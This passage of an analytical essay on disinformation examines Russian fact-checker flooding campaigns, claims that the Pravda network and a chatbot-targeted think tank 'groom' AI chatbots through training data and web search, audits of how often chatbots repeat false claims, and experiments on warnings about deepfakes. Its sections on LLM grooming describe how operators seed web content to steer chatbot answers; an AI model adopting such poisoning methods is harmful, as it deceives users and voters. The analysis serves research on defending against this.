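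PGI's worry that small, dangerous operations were getting past distracted defenders is more speculative, because PGI did not identify one. The operators also aren't responsible for all the wasted effort. Platforms have to keep blocking new addresses, but analysts choose to publish more charts of the same network. Commercial firms have their own reasons to write about a famous campaign, and they could save some of that time by stopping.

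### Fact-checkers who stopped checking

Some fact-checkers have become harder to distract. *Operation Overload in SEE*, an article by SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in Southeast Europe, reports that they were still receiving the emails in 2025 but were no longer overloaded by them. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian outlet Faktograf said that the first few had seemed like genuine inquiries, but that suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups followed. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje, in Serbia, called the emails "a pretty stereotypical bot job" and came to recognise their repeated use of words like "scandal" and "shock".

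Fact-checkers warned each other, shared examples with CheckFirst and trained younger colleagues. They could then ignore most of the emails, even while the operation's output was rising sharply. This is good evidence that the number of fakes is a poor measure of the burden on fact-checkers.

The evidence comes from only a few newsrooms, however, and none of them published their hours before and after the emails began. They may also not have been the hardest hit, since the emails to the Serbian outlet always came in English and the operation's main targets were elsewhere. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje, in Montenegro, regretted "every wasted minute" but said the emails had never disrupted the newsroom's overall work.

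Ignoring emails is also risky, because ordinary readers send fact-checkers genuine requests, and a strict filter could discard them along with the fakes. Radojević had the opposite worry, that after months of harmless links someone might stop being careful and click on one that installed spyware.

Platforms have reduced the work too. ISD found that X had removed 73% of the operation's posts in its sample from the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% the quarter before, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. ISD saw little sign of real interest in the posts that remained. It recommended that researchers report on the operation only if it attracted real engagement, changed its tactics or left patterns in large datasets that could help people detect it.

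CheckFirst advised journalists not to report on isolated fakes and to explain the wider campaign whenever they mention one. DW took this approach in an August 2026 fact-check, in which Smirnova explained how long the operation had been running and which elections it had targeted. A single article like this can prepare readers for future fakes by teaching them to suspect a format, such as a shocking video with a familiar logo, without repeating every accusation.

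This still gives the operators some publicity. Maristany de las Casas thought their aims had broadened from overwhelming newsrooms to generating headlines that overstated their influence, and an article about the campaign can produce such headlines just as well as an article about a single fake. German coverage also involved some of the duplication that had annoyed PGI. After the magazine *Der Spiegel*, the broadcaster ARD's *Tagesschau* and the domestic intelligence service had all drawn attention to the operation, CeMAS and ISD published separate analyses on the same day.

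The duplication had some value, because two teams independently found a large campaign against the same elections. The ISD analysis also made the operators look less impressive. Only seven of the 269 posts were in German. One Spanish post called Germany's Free Democratic Party (FDP) the "SvDP", an abbreviation of its Russian name. The operators posted only on weekdays, and more than 60% of the posts appeared between 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. German time, so a small newsroom could concentrate its monitoring on those hours.

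However, the operators have found targets that make recognition less useful. They used to focus on wars, national leaders and major events, but in 2026 they accused individual candidates in state and local elections of crimes including murder and fraud. Smirnova told DW that this was unusual for a Russian campaign. One candidate for the left-wing party Die Linke faced four very different accusations in three weeks.

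A fact-checker can tell from the format that such a video comes from Matryoshka, but a voter will still want to know whether the candidate is under investigation. The German broadcaster ZDF contacted the relevant authorities, who confirmed there were no proceedings related to the operation's claims. AI doesn't speed up this kind of check, and a local newspaper may have nobody free to do it. Smirnova and Meyer counted 53 politicians falsely accused in the videos, many of them little known outside their districts.

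## Did warnings about manipulated chatbots overstate the manipulation?

In March 2025, NewsGuard warned that people who ask chatbots about the news could get Russian propaganda in reply. It had tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites 33% of the time. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland ran a similar test that April, and only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. If ordinary users' experience is closer to the second result, NewsGuard overstated how much influence the people behind the websites had over chatbots.

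The websites form the Pravda ("truth" in Russian) network. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*, the network began in April 2022, and the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. VIGINUM traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites publish no original reporting and mostly use machine translation to copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard counted 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

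### Two routes into an answer

Suppose the marketing firm fighting the container port publishes 500 web pages claiming that a dredging company dumped mercury in a particular bay. The claim could reach a chatbot's users through the chatbot's training data, because AI companies train their models on huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web. If the firm's pages are in the collection and get past the AI company's filters, the model may learn the claim and repeat it months later, usually without a source.

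The claim could also reach users through live web search. Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web and summarising some of the pages they find. A chatbot can repeat the mercury story this way even if the story wasn't in its model's training data, and it will often link to the firm's page.

A link to the firm's page therefore shows that the chatbot's search found it, but doesn't show that the model learned anything from it. Finding the page in a training archive doesn't show that any chatbot repeats the claim. It is also much harder to remove something a model has learned than to block a website from a chatbot's searches, which a company can do quickly.

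In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote for NewsGuard that a Moscow-based network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning live search. But they also wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles were now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, which a test of a few hundred answers could not show. Others then wrote that the network was targeting training data instead. Meduza (2025) did so in its title, even though it quoted the words about retrieved data, and Alliance for Securing Democracy did so in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

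A year later, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provided better evidence about training data. It reported that Pravda articles were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, and found further signs that models had taken in some of the material. This makes it plausible that training on Pravda articles affects what chatbots say. But the archive is enormous and developers filter it, so finding some of the articles there doesn't show how often a chatbot repeats a false claim because of them.

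### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

The later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), was published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. The table compares it with NewsGuard's audit, using the description of NewsGuard's method given in InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry publication.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
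|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Chatbots | Ten | Four (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Language | English in the published examples | English only |
| Scoring | Repeated the claim, gave no answer, or debunked it | Supported the claim or did not, and linked to a Pravda site or did not |
| Result | 34% repeated, 18% no answer, 48% debunked | 5% supported the claim, 8% linked to a Pravda site |

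NewsGuard's three prompt styles probably account for part of the gap. Its 2024 audit used a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it (Sadeghi, 2024). If chatbots repeated a claim in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 30% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to would-be propagandists, the average would be 33%. A curious person who asked a neutral question would face a risk of only 10%. These numbers are invented, but any average over the three styles has the same problem.

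Small changes in wording can also matter. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), one of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. Asking why assumes the false claim is true, and a chatbot that tries to be helpful may accept it.

Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard's claims, which allows a rough check. Those five questions produced 160 of the 416 answers. Only 21 answers in the whole study supported a false claim, so even if all 21 were among the 160, the rate for those questions would be 13%. The choice of claims therefore can't explain the whole difference. The wording, the chatbots and the date probably explain much of the rest.

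How often the chatbots linked to Pravda sites depended on the questions. None of the 96 answers to three questions about widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, contained a Pravda link. Of the 160 answers about NewsGuard's claims, 14 contained one (9%). The other five questions closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including one claiming that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of those 160 answers contained a link (13%).

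The choice of chatbot mattered even more. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, and Grok gave the other six. A researcher who tested only Copilot would have reported a rate of 27%, and one who tested only ChatGPT and Gemini would have reported zero.

Alyukov and colleagues also accused NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it. That criticism seems too strong, because NewsGuard's published results list debunks separately, but it may apply to answers that repeated a claim with a disclaimer. In the 2024 audit, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer, according to the scoring reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NewsGuard combined the two groups to get 32%. Counting only the answers without disclaimers would have given 27%.

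The 2024 audit used claims from a different Russian network, yet its result was almost the same as the 2025 one. The one-in-three figure may therefore reflect how NewsGuard questioned the chatbots at least as much as anything the Pravda network did.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues thought that data voids explained the Pravda links better than manipulation did. A data void is a search topic with few reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the results. If someone asks a chatbot whether the container port will harm fish, it can find newspaper articles and environmental studies. If they ask whether a particular company dumped mercury in a particular bay on March 3, the only relevant pages may be the firm's.

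The rival explanation was "LLM grooming", which means publishing material so that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will learn it or find it. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only in answers about narrow claims. They also noted that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, so it doesn't seem to be looking for gaps in that coverage.

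This is good evidence against the idea that Pravda had taken over chatbots' answers about the war. But data voids and grooming can both be involved, since a chatbot can use a page because of a data void even if somebody published that page to groom chatbots. An operator who publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill some voids without looking for them. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, described grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and Riddle Russia argued that the two audits don't contradict each other. A NewsGuard author had discussed data voids in Lawfare four months before the critical study appeared.

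The study is much weaker evidence about training data. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, but it never linked to a Pravda site. Those answers could have come from its training data, from other websites, or from the model making things up. The researchers thought invention was unlikely to be the main cause because different chatbots made the same mistakes, but they said they couldn't rule it out. Models that had learned from the same false articles would also be expected to make the same mistakes.

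Another limitation is that the questions were only in English. Reliable coverage of an obscure claim about Armenia is probably scarcer in a language with few newspapers, so the voids there may be larger. Few answers endorsed a false claim, but a third of the answers that linked to Pravda without endorsing its claims presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader could think that a baseless story was an open question.

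### Did the warnings help the network?

Warnings could have improved the Pravda network's search rankings or the reputation of the people behind it. Search engines treat a link from a respected website as a sign that a page is worth reading, according to a Carnegie Mellon University account of how operators abuse this system. A newspaper that links to a Pravda article while warning readers about it could therefore make the article easier for people and chatbots to find.

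The best evidence on links to the network suggests that most did not come from warnings. ISD found that hundreds of English-language websites linked to it. Down (2025), in *Hundreds of websites are now linking to pro-Russia propaganda*, reported that more than 80% of the citations ISD analysed treated the network as a credible source, so at most a fifth could have been warnings. Those warnings might matter more than their number suggests, since a link from a major newspaper probably counts for more than one from an obscure blog. But ISD did not study whether the links raised the sites' rankings.

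DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia's volunteer editors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources. This could also help the network through both routes, because AI companies train models on Wikipedia and chatbots find it in searches. However, ISD noted that popular chatbots rarely cited Pravda links in another of its studies.

Defenders can easily avoid adding to the problem by naming a site without linking to it. But Alyukov and colleagues, who warned against exaggerating the network's power, printed the full addresses of two Pravda articles in their bibliography.

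NewsGuard's report may have done more for the reputation of the people spreading the propaganda. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff turned Moscow propagandist, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez quoted him and wrote that their audit had validated his promise. An American company had publicly endorsed his claim, which is the kind of outside proof that the Social Design Agency collected for its funders. But the studies of the Pravda network do not report that Dougan or the network's operators used the coverage this way, so the benefit remains a reasonable suspicion.

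The warning may also have made chatbots more accurate. When a false claim becomes famous, journalists and fact-checkers write about it, which gives chatbots better sources to find. A writer at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's questions that November, and ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer described the test as anecdotal, and improvements to the chatbots could have produced the same result. Still, Alyukov and colleagues ran their audit on April 22, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. NewsGuard's warning may have shrunk some of the voids by then, which would make the two audits harder to compare.

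### The false video about James Talarico

The models in both audits are now old, but chatbots that search the web still have the same weakness. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, and accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably made with AI. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that had spread invented stories about Zelenskyy.

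Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's Gemini, the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results, and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter.

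Live search is the only plausible route, since nobody had trained these models on a day-old video. The case also fits the data void explanation well, because for the first few hours there was no authoritative answer to the accusation. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026), a fact-check dated October 21, reported that the real man whose name the speaker had used said he was not the man in the video.

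NewsGuard's question was also much more natural than a question about 13 laboratories in Armenia. A Texan who had heard about the video might well have typed it, so it was important for a chatbot to get it right. It was a hard test because the man in the video had accused Talarico, so a bare "yes" would have been literally true but would have misled anyone who didn't know that the accuser was fake.

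Jessica Brandt argued in the Council on Foreign Relations article that chatbots had given the accusation "the authority of an answer rather than a post". She thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted chatbots or had benefited by accident. The operators had made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, so they had a reason to make the video whether or not chatbots repeated it. NewsGuard's test doesn't show how many people asked chatbots the question, and that number could be tiny compared with the video's 850,000 viewers.

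### A think tank for chatbots

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy was openly designed with AI systems in mind. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), its website published 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, in nine days in August 2026. All but one of the headlines began with a question of the kind people ask chatbots, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports read like neutral research but consistently presented evidence in ways that weakened criticism of Israel. They cited one study of antisemitic Facebook comments 454 times, including in reports about land registration.

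Piro, a New York production company, ran the site for the Israeli government's advertising agency and registered it with the US Justice Department. The firm advertised a service to write material that suits how AI models judge credibility. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 reports through a detection program for its article *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), and the program rated 11 as AI-written with high confidence. Piro's co-founder said the firm's job was to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record and counter misinformation about Israel.

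The Hanover Institute is a borderline case of an influence operation because it did not fully hide its sponsor. A notice at the bottom of every page disclosed the foreign client, and the institute's report *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is in the Justice Department's public files. But the site named no researchers, and its funding page originally said it had no outside funding. A chatbot that summarises a report may also leave out the notice, and people who read only the summary would then not see it.

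The evidence that the Hanover Institute influenced chatbots is thin. When the Guardian asked ChatGPT for the institute's new research, the chatbot linked to four reports and warned of "significant controversy" over the institute's funding and purpose. Anyone who asks for the institute by name will find it, just as anyone who asks about 13 Armenian laboratories may find Pravda. A better test would be to ask about Gaza without mentioning the institute. Many news organisations, courts and UN agencies have written about the war, so there should be fewer gaps for the institute's reports to fill.

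The chatbot's warning came from press coverage, including reporting by the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft. That coverage clearly improved the chatbot's answer, and it may also have interrupted the project. The Guardian found that the site had published no reports after August 14, the day the first news story appeared.

The Guardian could not find the institute in Common Crawl because its reports came out after the July crawl closed. Seven older websites from the same Israeli campaign, run by the American firm Clock Tower X, appeared 294 times in the July index. Responsible Statecraft cited a Drop Site investigation that said Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on data from those sites. The index alone can't establish this, for the same reason it couldn't for Pravda. In March, Washington Examiner reporters had failed to get three chatbots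 to cite the sites at all (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*). They tested live search, so their result doesn't refute the claim about training.

### A real weakness and an unproven skill

Chatbots that search the web can repeat false claims when reliable pages are scarce. The Talarico case is a clear example, and NewsGuard reported others in 2026. Decode39 describes a case in which Claude was asked about a false claim that 450 Ukrainians died every month trying to cross a river into Hungary to avoid military service. Eleven Pravda sites had spread the claim. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths across all of the country's borders in four years.

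How often this happens to ordinary users is unknown, because researchers choose the questions in every audit. AI companies could answer much of this from their own records, and Alyukov and colleagues asked them to publish summaries of how people use chatbots. Researchers also have trouble explaining why a chatbot chose one source over another. A Berlin research centre put 675 news queries to five AI systems and criticised the lack of transparency about how they select sources, according to a July 2026 summary of the study by EU DisinfoLab.

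The Pravda network mostly copies and translates, which takes persistence and cheap computing rather than knowledge of how chatbots work. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence AI models, but that doesn't show that it succeeds. Piro and Clock Tower X do claim expertise, though they have the usual reasons to exaggerate it. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, told the Guardian that both firms' work was influencing chatbots but not the opinion polls that Israel cared about. One Israeli official complained that the government had "paid a lot of money" for public diplomacy and that the situation had only got worse.

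NewsGuard had good reason to publish its audit in 2025, because chatbots were repeating false claims and their makers needed to know. But it could have reported the results for neutral, leading and malicious questions separately, and told users to be careful with obscure or very recent claims, without declaring that Dougan's promise had come true.

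## What do warnings do to the people who hear them?

Someone who hears that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda may become better at spotting it, or may trust all chatbot answers less. Either reaction can protect people from a false claim, so the two are easy to confuse. But general distrust also makes people reject true information, and it helps operators who use perception hacking.

### Better judgement or more doubt

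Suppose Maria, a voter in the country with the container port, reads 100 true posts and 100 false posts about it and marks the ones she thinks are false. She marks 60 of the false posts, so her hit rate, the share of false posts she catches, is 60%. She also marks 20 of the true posts, so her false-alarm rate, the share of true posts she wrongly rejects, is 20%. Then she hears a warning about fake posts and repeats the test with new ones. The table shows two possible results.

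| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 20% | 140 |
| After it, if she judges better | 80% | 10% | 170 |
| After it, if she doubts everything more | 80% | 40% | 140 |

If Maria catches 20 more false posts after hearing a warning, she may have become better at telling true posts from false ones, or she may just doubt everything more. A researcher who showed her only false posts couldn't tell which had happened. If she just doubts everything more, she also rejects 20 more true posts, and her judgement is no better than before.

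Outside an experiment, she would do worse, because most of what people read is not fake. If only 20 posts in 1,000 were false, the extra doubt would help her catch four more of them but also make her reject 196 more true ones.

### A warning above a video

A deepfake is a realistic computer-made video or recording of someone saying or doing something they didn't. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a simple warning about deepfakes in two online experiments with Americans in 2020.

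In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About half saw the real recording and the rest saw a deepfake version. Half of each group saw a note above the video warning that computers could now make people "appear to say things they've never said". The note did not say that this video was fake.

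Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the warning probably left people's judgement about as poor as before. The share of people who correctly identified the deepfake rose from 24% to 35%, but this doesn't show better judgement, because the warning also made people more suspicious of the real video.

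The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The 1,925 participants all knew Romney's party, so the promise might have surprised them. Among those who saw the warning, 35% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24% of the others. The warning also cut by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

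The two experiments are good evidence that a vague warning can make people reject a real video. But this warning was unlikely to help, because participants couldn't tell the real essential-oils video from the deepfake even without a warning, and it gave them nothing to look for. Its position directly above the video may also have seemed like a hint that the video was fake. Ternovski and colleagues cautioned that other ways of informing people about deepfakes might not have the same effect.

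### Fact-checks, tips and news stories

Between August and October 2022, researchers compared six kinds of warning in experiments with 2,008 Americans, 2,147 Poles and 1,972 people in Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page and then rated the accuracy of two false claims and three true ones on a scale from 1 to 4. The table shows how each kind of post changed the results in the United States and Poland, compared with a control group. A dash means no statistically clear change.

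| Type of post | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check that stresses the evidence | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | +0.10 | – | +0.16 |
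| News story about misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | – | +0.13 |
| The same, with the context that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 | – | +0.14 |

None of the posts had a clear effect in Hong Kong, possibly because the sample there included few older people.

As the researchers concluded, most of these efforts also make people more sceptical of true information, but the size of this effect varies a lot. In the United States, the fact-check that stressed who had made the claim reduced belief in false claims about three times as much as it reduced belief in true ones. The ordinary news story reduced both by about the same amount, much like Maria's general doubt.

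At a reviewer's request, the researchers also measured how well people told true claims from false ones, by subtracting the average rating of the false claims from that of the true ones. By this measure, both fact-checks improved Americans' judgement, and the other posts made no clear difference. In Poland, the ordinary news story made people's judgement worse.

### Alarm about manipulation

A warning can also affect how people feel about their political system. In *Russian meddling in U.S. elections*, Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022) had 916 American social media users read news reports about the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm. Some reports described the agency's effect on Americans' behaviour as certain, and others described it as uncertain.

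The reports did not significantly change how much people thought the trolls had influenced the general public. The reports' degree of certainty did affect how much people thought Republicans and Democrats had each been influenced. Those beliefs were related to people's confidence in the 2016 and 2020 elections and their satisfaction with democracy. The evidence for this last link is weaker, because the researchers could randomly assign the news reports but not the beliefs. Someone who already distrusts elections may be quicker to think the other party's voters were fooled.

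In May 2022, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch divided 1,790 Americans into three groups for *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024). The first group read an alarmist article that stressed the dangers of disinformation. The second read a balanced article that cited the same research but added findings about disinformation's limited reach and effects. The third read no article.

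People who read no article already rated made-up news a serious problem, at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The alarmist article raised this by only 0.17 points, while the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. Concern had little room to rise, and it may have even less now. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 essay on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content.

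The alarmist article also reduced satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points and raised support for restricting speech online by the same amount. Both effects were only just statistically significant, and the balanced article had neither. Neither article changed people's willingness to accept election results or their support for democracy as a system.

The balanced article clearly made people less afraid, but the experiment did not test whether they could still recognise a false claim. The three-country study tested something similar, and the added context did not stop people from doubting true claims. Balanced reporting may therefore be better at calming people than at protecting their trust in accurate news.

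### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can call it fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, writing about deepfakes in 2019, called the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend."

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with 15,287 American adults, on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. One version stressed that it was hard to know what to believe any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

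When people read a written story, the lie raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing, by 0.17 standard deviations if it stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 if it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of people opposed the politician when there was no response, but only 32% to 34% did after reading either version of the lie. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

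The lie mostly failed against video. The researchers tested both versions of it in two experiments, and three of the four comparisons showed no clear benefit. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggested that the recent midterm elections might have made people more partisan, or that deepfakes had become more familiar. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% in February 2021 to 8%. But the two experiments used different survey platforms, so differences between the participants could also explain the change.

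Calling the story fake did not reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent. Trust was lower after the story was called fake than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right.

The benefit of calling a story fake may not depend much on public awareness of fakes. In the third experiment, some politicians denied the story without mentioning misinformation. Calling it fake produced 0.06 standard deviations more support than this plain denial, but the difference was not statistically significant. Plain denial, which politicians used long before deepfakes, may therefore work almost as well.

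The main comparisons also did not vary whether participants had heard a warning about fakes. They show that a politician can gain by lying about evidence, but not that public warnings increase the gain. To test whether they do, researchers could warn half the participants about deepfakes, show everyone a real scandal and then have the politician deny it. The Romney experiment comes closest to this test, since a warning alone made more people reject a real video.

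### A newer result with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought it was too early to conclude that falsely calling a real video a deepfake doesn't work. For *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, they showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. The study took place in early 2024. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read an invented statement that either called the clip a deepfake or apologised.

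People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability much higher than people who read an apology. The averages for the two politicians were 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 after the claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The claim also made people more likely to think the real clip was fake, but it did not change their trust in the media.

This is a large effect, but much of it may have come from the apology harming the politician, since it admitted to something embarrassing. In the researchers' own analysis, the belief that the clip was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference. The experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing, so it shows only that lying worked better than confessing, which is less surprising than if lying had worked better than silence. Most of the participants were students, and they were judging unfamiliar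 politicians from another country.

There is also some evidence that a correction helps. In another experiment by the American team, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

### Blaming AI in practice

On September 2, 2025, President Donald Trump was asked about a video of someone throwing objects out of an upper White House window. He said it was "probably AI", although his press team had already indicated to reporters that it was real, according to ISPR's *Liar's dividend*, a reposted news analysis. Time published a White House official's statement that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Newsday (2025) reported that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found the video's shadows physically consistent and detected no AI watermarks.

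Trump also said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". The remark is good evidence that a politician can see why the excuse is attractive. It doesn't show that the excuse works, since the video was fairly harmless and nobody measured whether people believed Trump.

Sometimes nobody can establish whether the person denying a recording is lying. In the summer of 2026, an audio clip spread online. In it, a voice identified as that of Moss, a congressional candidate in Michigan, said the whole purpose of the campaign was to ensure US support for Israel. NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’* reported the candidate's denial. According to Jewish World Review, the voice technology company ElevenLabs said its tool had not made the clip, but many other tools could have, and two experts could not authenticate the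 recording.

Moss needs voters to know how easily someone can copy a voice if the clip is fake, but that knowledge also makes a false denial more believable if the clip is real. The election doesn't help settle how voters reacted, because an advocacy group's post of the clip, which drew more than 1.5 million views, went up on August 7, three days after Moss had won the primary by more than 26,000 votes.

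Honest politicians may also find it hard to prove that a video is fake. Schiff and colleagues pointed out that if people tend to believe video, a politician who truthfully calls one a deepfake may get little benefit.

### Can people learn to judge better?

The main reply to these findings is that warnings can teach people something useful as well as alarm them. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reported that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Earlier experiments also found that some forms of inoculation, or preparing people for misinformation before they encounter it, helped somewhat. Ternovski and colleagues noted that the results varied with people's digital skills, political knowledge and party loyalty, and with the content of the deepfake.

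A higher hit rate is useful only if the false-alarm rate doesn't rise with it. Researchers who measure both can still disagree about how to combine them. The simplest score subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. Maria's score is 40 percentage points before the warning (60 minus 20), and it stays at 40 if she doubts everything more (80 minus 40).

Signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's accuracy from their general readiness to say "fake", uses a different score called d′ ("d-prime"). It converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and then subtracts:

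d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The letter z stands for the conversion. Maria's d′ is 1.09 before the warning and still 1.09 after it, when her rates are 80% and 40%, so both methods show no improvement. If a stronger warning raised her rates to 95% and 55%, the subtraction would still give 40, but d′ would rise to 1.52. A researcher using d′ could then report a clear improvement while one using subtraction reported none, even though Maria would be rejecting more than half of all true posts.

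Neither score reflects how common false posts are. The three-country researchers argued that this matters because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so the harm from a small increase in doubt could outweigh the benefit of a small decrease in false belief. Their argument is convincing for general warnings, but less so for warnings about a fake that could cause serious harm, such as a false recording released the night before an election, because one mistake may matter more than many ordinary ones.

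Training can also become outdated. In five experiments with 2,215 participants, people found deepfakes of political speeches harder to recognise when the voice came from AI software than when it came from an actor. A lesson about unnatural voices would be less useful against fakes with more convincing voices. Recognising a fake may not undo the damage either. PsyPost described experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake.

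### Labels on AI-generated posts

A platform can attach a label to a particular post instead of warning people about AI in general. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, published in 2025, researchers tested labels that explained how an image was made and labels that said it might mislead people. All the labels reduced belief.

However, the experiments focused on misleading images, so they mainly provide evidence about the hit rate. People also use AI to illustrate true stories, and a label that reduces belief in those stories would raise the false-alarm rate. A label that says an image could mislead people should cause fewer false alarms than one that only says AI made it, if whoever applies the label has judged the image correctly.

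Labels may also make people trust unlabelled content too much. Ternovski and colleagues cited earlier research in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Someone used to seeing labels on AI images may assume that an unlabelled image is a photograph.

Researchers are also starting to ask about the opposite problem, when people call real images fake. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a November study of credits on AI-generated posts, asked participants how easy it would be to convince others that a real photo or video was AI-generated. The answers can show how easily participants think others would be misled, which may differ from how they would react to such a claim themselves.

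### The least harmful warnings

Fact-checking a particular claim is the best-supported choice. In the three-country study, both types of fact-check reduced false beliefs in the United States and Poland. Each type also increased doubts about true claims in at least one of those countries, though usually by less than it reduced false beliefs.

Tips for spotting misinformation did not clearly increase doubt in either country, but they helped only in the United States, and only a little. A balanced account of the threat is a good way to avoid frightening people. Warnings did worst when they told people that fakes were common or convincing without giving them a way to identify one.

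Fact-checks can only address claims that have already been made, though, so they can't prepare people for new fakes. For that, the evidence slightly favours teaching people how to check a source over telling them to be suspicious. The tips for recognising biased news were meant to build this kind of judgement, but they increased doubt about true claims without clearly reducing belief in false ones.

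### From surveys to real life

Most of these experiments measured people's answers minutes after they had read a warning. When American participants in the three-country study were questioned again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. Neither the distrust caused by a single alarming article nor the protection from a single fact-check is therefore likely to last.

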